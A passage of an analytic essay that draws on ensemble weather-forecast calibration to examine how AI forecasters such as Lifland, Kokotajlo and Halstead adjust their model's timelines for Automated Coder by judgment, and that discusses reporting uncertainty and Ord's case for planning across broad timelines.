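4. Tomorrow, drop the oldest day, add the newest and fit the coefficients again.

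Gneiting and colleagues tested this on two-day forecasts for the Pacific Northwest in spring 2000, using an ensemble of five runs. If the outcome behaves like a sixth run, it is equally likely to take any of the six places in the ranking, so it should fall between the lowest and highest runs four times in six, or 66.7% of the time.

| | Pressure: outcomes inside | Average width (millibars) | Temperature: outcomes inside | Average width (°C) |
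|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 53.9% | 3.93 | 28.7% | 2.55 |
| Each run's bias corrected | 40.7% | 2.77 | 31.1% | 2.44 |
| Full correction | 65.9% | 4.71 | 68.6% | 5.43 |

The temperature intervals had to become more than twice as wide. Correcting only the bias of each run made the pressure intervals worse, because it pulled the five runs closer together.

The spread often added little information. For the pressure forecast of 25 May 2000, the fitted weight on the spread, d, was zero and the constant, c, was 5.74, which gives a standard deviation of 2.4 millibars however much the runs differed. *Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* reports that multiplying the spread by a constant gave worse forecasts than ignoring the spread. Only a formula that also added a constant compared well with using past errors alone. Multiplying and adding can produce the same variance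 in a single forecast, so a series of outcomes is needed to tell which is right.

### How many outcomes the correction needs

The ensemble in the Pacific Northwest ran on 102 days, for which there were 16,015 pressure readings and 56,489 temperature readings. A 40-day window contains about 6,300 pressure readings, but they carry as much information as far fewer independent readings because nearby stations have similar weather. The corrected intervals were too narrow with less than 30 days of data, and the forecasts slowly got worse with more than 45 days, probably because the seasons changed.

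The windows in other weather studies are similar in length. *Comparison of BMA and EMOS statistical calibration methods* (2013) recommends 35 days, and *Calibration of wind speed ensemble forecasts for power generation* (2021) uses 51. *Seamless multi-model postprocessing for air temperature forecasts in complex topography* (2020) uses 45, partly because weather services often change their models and a short window excludes errors from old versions.

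A forecaster can estimate the typical size of the errors to within about 10% from 50 independent outcomes, but estimating d can require many more. The correlation between the ensemble's variance and the squared error was 0.33 over the whole half-year, but only 0.11 in the 40 days before 25 May. Distinguishing a correlation of 0.33 from zero requires about 35 independent outcomes, and a correlation of 0.11 requires about 330.

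For milestones such as Automated Coder, AI forecasters have no outcomes. The coefficients also depend on lead time, so forecasters can't estimate them for a five-year forecast from errors in forecasts of next quarter's benchmark scores. A group that published a five-year forecast every quarter would have 40 resolved forecasts after about 15 years. But if all 40 were about the same milestone, they would share a single outcome. The group would probably also have changed its model several times by then.

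### Adjusting the dates by judgment

AI forecasters correct their models by judgment instead. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published their model's output alongside their own final forecasts, so readers can see what each of them changed.

Lifland moves the model's dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 as the median for a superhuman coder, while his own median was 2030. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. He adjusted the group's new model by less because the group had tested it more thoroughly. He also expects a shortage of training data to delay progress slightly, which the model leaves out by assuming that data improves in step with algorithms.

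No superhuman coder has arrived, so Lifland was judging his old forecast by newer ones, which can change. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow AI down substantially. That milestone is harder than a superhuman coder, and is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. If the 2027 forecast is right, both December 2028 and 2030 were too late for a superhuman coder, and Lifland's adjustment increased the error.

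Kokotajlo used the measured pace of *AI 2027* as a further check on the model:

new date = April 2025 + (scenario's date − April 2025) / pace

The scenario reaches Automated Coder after 21 months, at the start of 2027. At 75% of the scenario's pace, reaching it would take 28 months, until August 2027. At 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo moved his forecast one month earlier because of this calculation, and became slightly more confident because his other methods gave similar results.

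Rescaling the dates is like correcting a weather model's bias. It shifts the centre of the forecast but doesn't show how far rescaled dates usually miss, so it can't justify a narrower range. It also assumes the pace will stay the same. In August, AI's contribution to research was well behind the scenario, but by November the group calculated from METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario predicted for five months later.

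### The assumption behind Halstead's numbers

Halstead thought early tests of research taste and higher expected spending on data centres suggested an earlier Automated Coder than the model forecast. But he also thought coding speed-ups might level off if AI's reasoning about what is true, or its willingness to do what people want, improves too slowly, and that unknown problems should move the median later. Overall, he lowered the probability of an Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%, and the probability of one arriving by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

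We can treat his forecast as a mixture of the model and an alternative that he didn't specify. If the alternative has a weight of 20%, it must give a 20% chance by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2035:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Other weights produce the same forecast with different alternatives.

| Weight on the alternative | Its chance by January 2030 | Its chance by January 2035 |
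|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0% | 20% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 37% | 57% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

A weight much below 14% is impossible, because the alternative would need a negative probability of arrival by 2030.

Halstead didn't describe his adjustment this way, but doing so gives critics something specific to dispute. For 2030 to 2035, the model implies about a 20% chance each year that Automated Coder arrives, if it hasn't already. In the 20% version, the alternative implies about 6% every year. Critics can ask what would make progress that slow, and whether that scenario deserves a weight of 20%.

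The mixture also implies that Halstead should raise the alternative's weight from 20% to 40% if there is no Automated Coder by January 2030, and to 60% if there is still none by January 2035.

If the time until Automated Coder follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, Halstead's adjustment moved the median about six months later and increased the standard deviation by 29%. The 29% is rough, and falls to 11% if "nearly 90%" means 88%. By comparison, the longer-range Heathrow weather forecasts needed about 20% more spread, and Farmer and Lafond's errors were about 40% larger than a plain random walk predicted. Halstead's correction is therefore not large by the standards of other fields, and may be too small.

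Halstead changed the simulated takeoff lengths directly. He gave each simulation a maximum length of two years, five years or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability, to allow for AI's help with making chips. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum to allow for unknown delays.

Readers can check the assumptions in these rules. The maximum halves the model's probability of a takeoff longer than five years, whatever that probability was. If it was 40%, his rule still leaves 20%, which seems too high for something he considers quite unlikely. The minimum removes a quarter of the probability of a takeoff shorter than six months.

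### Whether to adjust at all

Critics could object that these adjustments are arbitrary. No data determined that Halstead should subtract ten percentage points instead of five or twenty, and judgments like this are often unstable. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's April update, one commenter placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked at his numbers again, decided this was inaccurate and admitted that his views weren't very stable. Forecasters who adjust a model after seeing its output can also return to what they believed before they built it.

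Leaving a model's output unchanged is a judgment too, because it gives every alternative zero weight and so assumes that the model is complete. That assumption failed for weather models, which use well-tested physics, so it is very unlikely to hold for a model of AI progress whose inputs are partly guesses. The case for making some correction is strong, even though the evidence doesn't determine how large it should be.

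The direction of the correction is also uncertain, because unknown problems can make a model predict progress that is too slow or too fast. In August, Halstead and Lifland both moved their dates later than the model's, but by November both expected faster progress than before.

Forecasters can make their adjustments less arbitrary by naming the alternatives to the model. One might be that Naam is right and AI performs much worse on real research than benchmarks suggest, and another that AI has already started a lasting acceleration. Suppose a forecaster puts 15% weight on the first, under which Automated Coder has a 15% chance of arriving by 2030, and 10% on the second, under which the chance is 95%. With the remaining 75% on the model, the combined chance is 64%. These numbers are invented, but a forecaster could revise each weight given new evidence about real research tasks or the pace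 of progress. It is harder to say what evidence should change a weight on "unknown unknowns".

Forecasters who can't see METR's redacted evidence have good reason to keep some probability on the acceleration being small or temporary. Even Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, found it hard to say how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

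### Reporting the forecast

A useful report gives the full probability curve, the definition of the milestone and any conditions. It also shows the model's output next to the adjusted forecast, so that people can later score both. Halstead's 60% has a better expected Brier score than the model's 70% if the true chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 is below 65%. One outcome isn't enough to tell which forecast was better, but a long record of paired forecasts could show whether someone's adjustments usually help.

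The report should also say how much of the uncertainty comes from each source. For a yes-or-no question, the total variance is p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for Halstead's 60%. In the mixture with a 20% alternative, the disagreement between the model and the alternative contributes

0.8 × (0.7 − 0.6)² + 0.2 × (0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.04

This is one-sixth of the total, so five-sixths would remain even if someone established which of the two was right. When forecasting the date itself, a modeller can divide the variance further, for example among measurements of present capability, other inputs and the choice of equations.

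Short summaries often lose these details. Mother Jones quotes Kokotajlo as writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The underlying forecast is that a particular milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if there is no major deliberate slowdown. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance for the same forecast at a little under 50%.

### Planning across broad timelines

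In his Forethought essay on broad timelines, the philosopher Toby Ord thinks people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates instead of choosing a short or long timeline. Well-informed experts disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume that many equally capable people are wrong. He also warns that uncertainty doesn't justify picking a convenient date. If a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of a nearby town can't plan as if it won't. Governments also can't wait for the uncertainty to disappear, because by then it will be too late for most responses.

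Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field. A book takes about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. If a project takes t years and would be worthless after AI arrives, it keeps a share 1 − F(t) of its value, where F(t) is the probability that AI arrives within t years.

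The strongest objection is that work aimed at early arrival may accomplish more, because fewer people are working on the problem now, the near future is easier to plan for, and early arrival may be more dangerous. If the probability of AI arriving within five years is 20%, as Ord estimates, work that helps only in that case must be more than four times as valuable when it helps as work that helps only later, to have the higher expected value. At 50%, it only has to be more valuable. Critics add that work aimed at early arrival often remains useful if AI arrives late, while slow projects are useless if AI arrives before they finish. Ord accepts that the current neglect of AI safety can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

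The case for slow projects also depends on the forecast. If a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027 and transformative AI soon follows, a five-year project started now will finish too late. Anyone who thinks this is more likely than not should expect such a project to lose more than half its value, unless people slow AI down.

Others object to Ord's definition of transformative AI. He describes it loosely as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The two might happen years apart, and people may disagree about whether the first has happened. A stricter milestone, such as AI that can do 99% of remote jobs, would be easier to check. But planners would then also have to forecast how long before or after that milestone they must finish their work.

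thezvi agrees that plans should cover both early and late arrival. He rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, as well as plans that assume AI arrives in 2027 and have no fallback if it doesn't. But he has not seen any plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, and concludes that people need more time.
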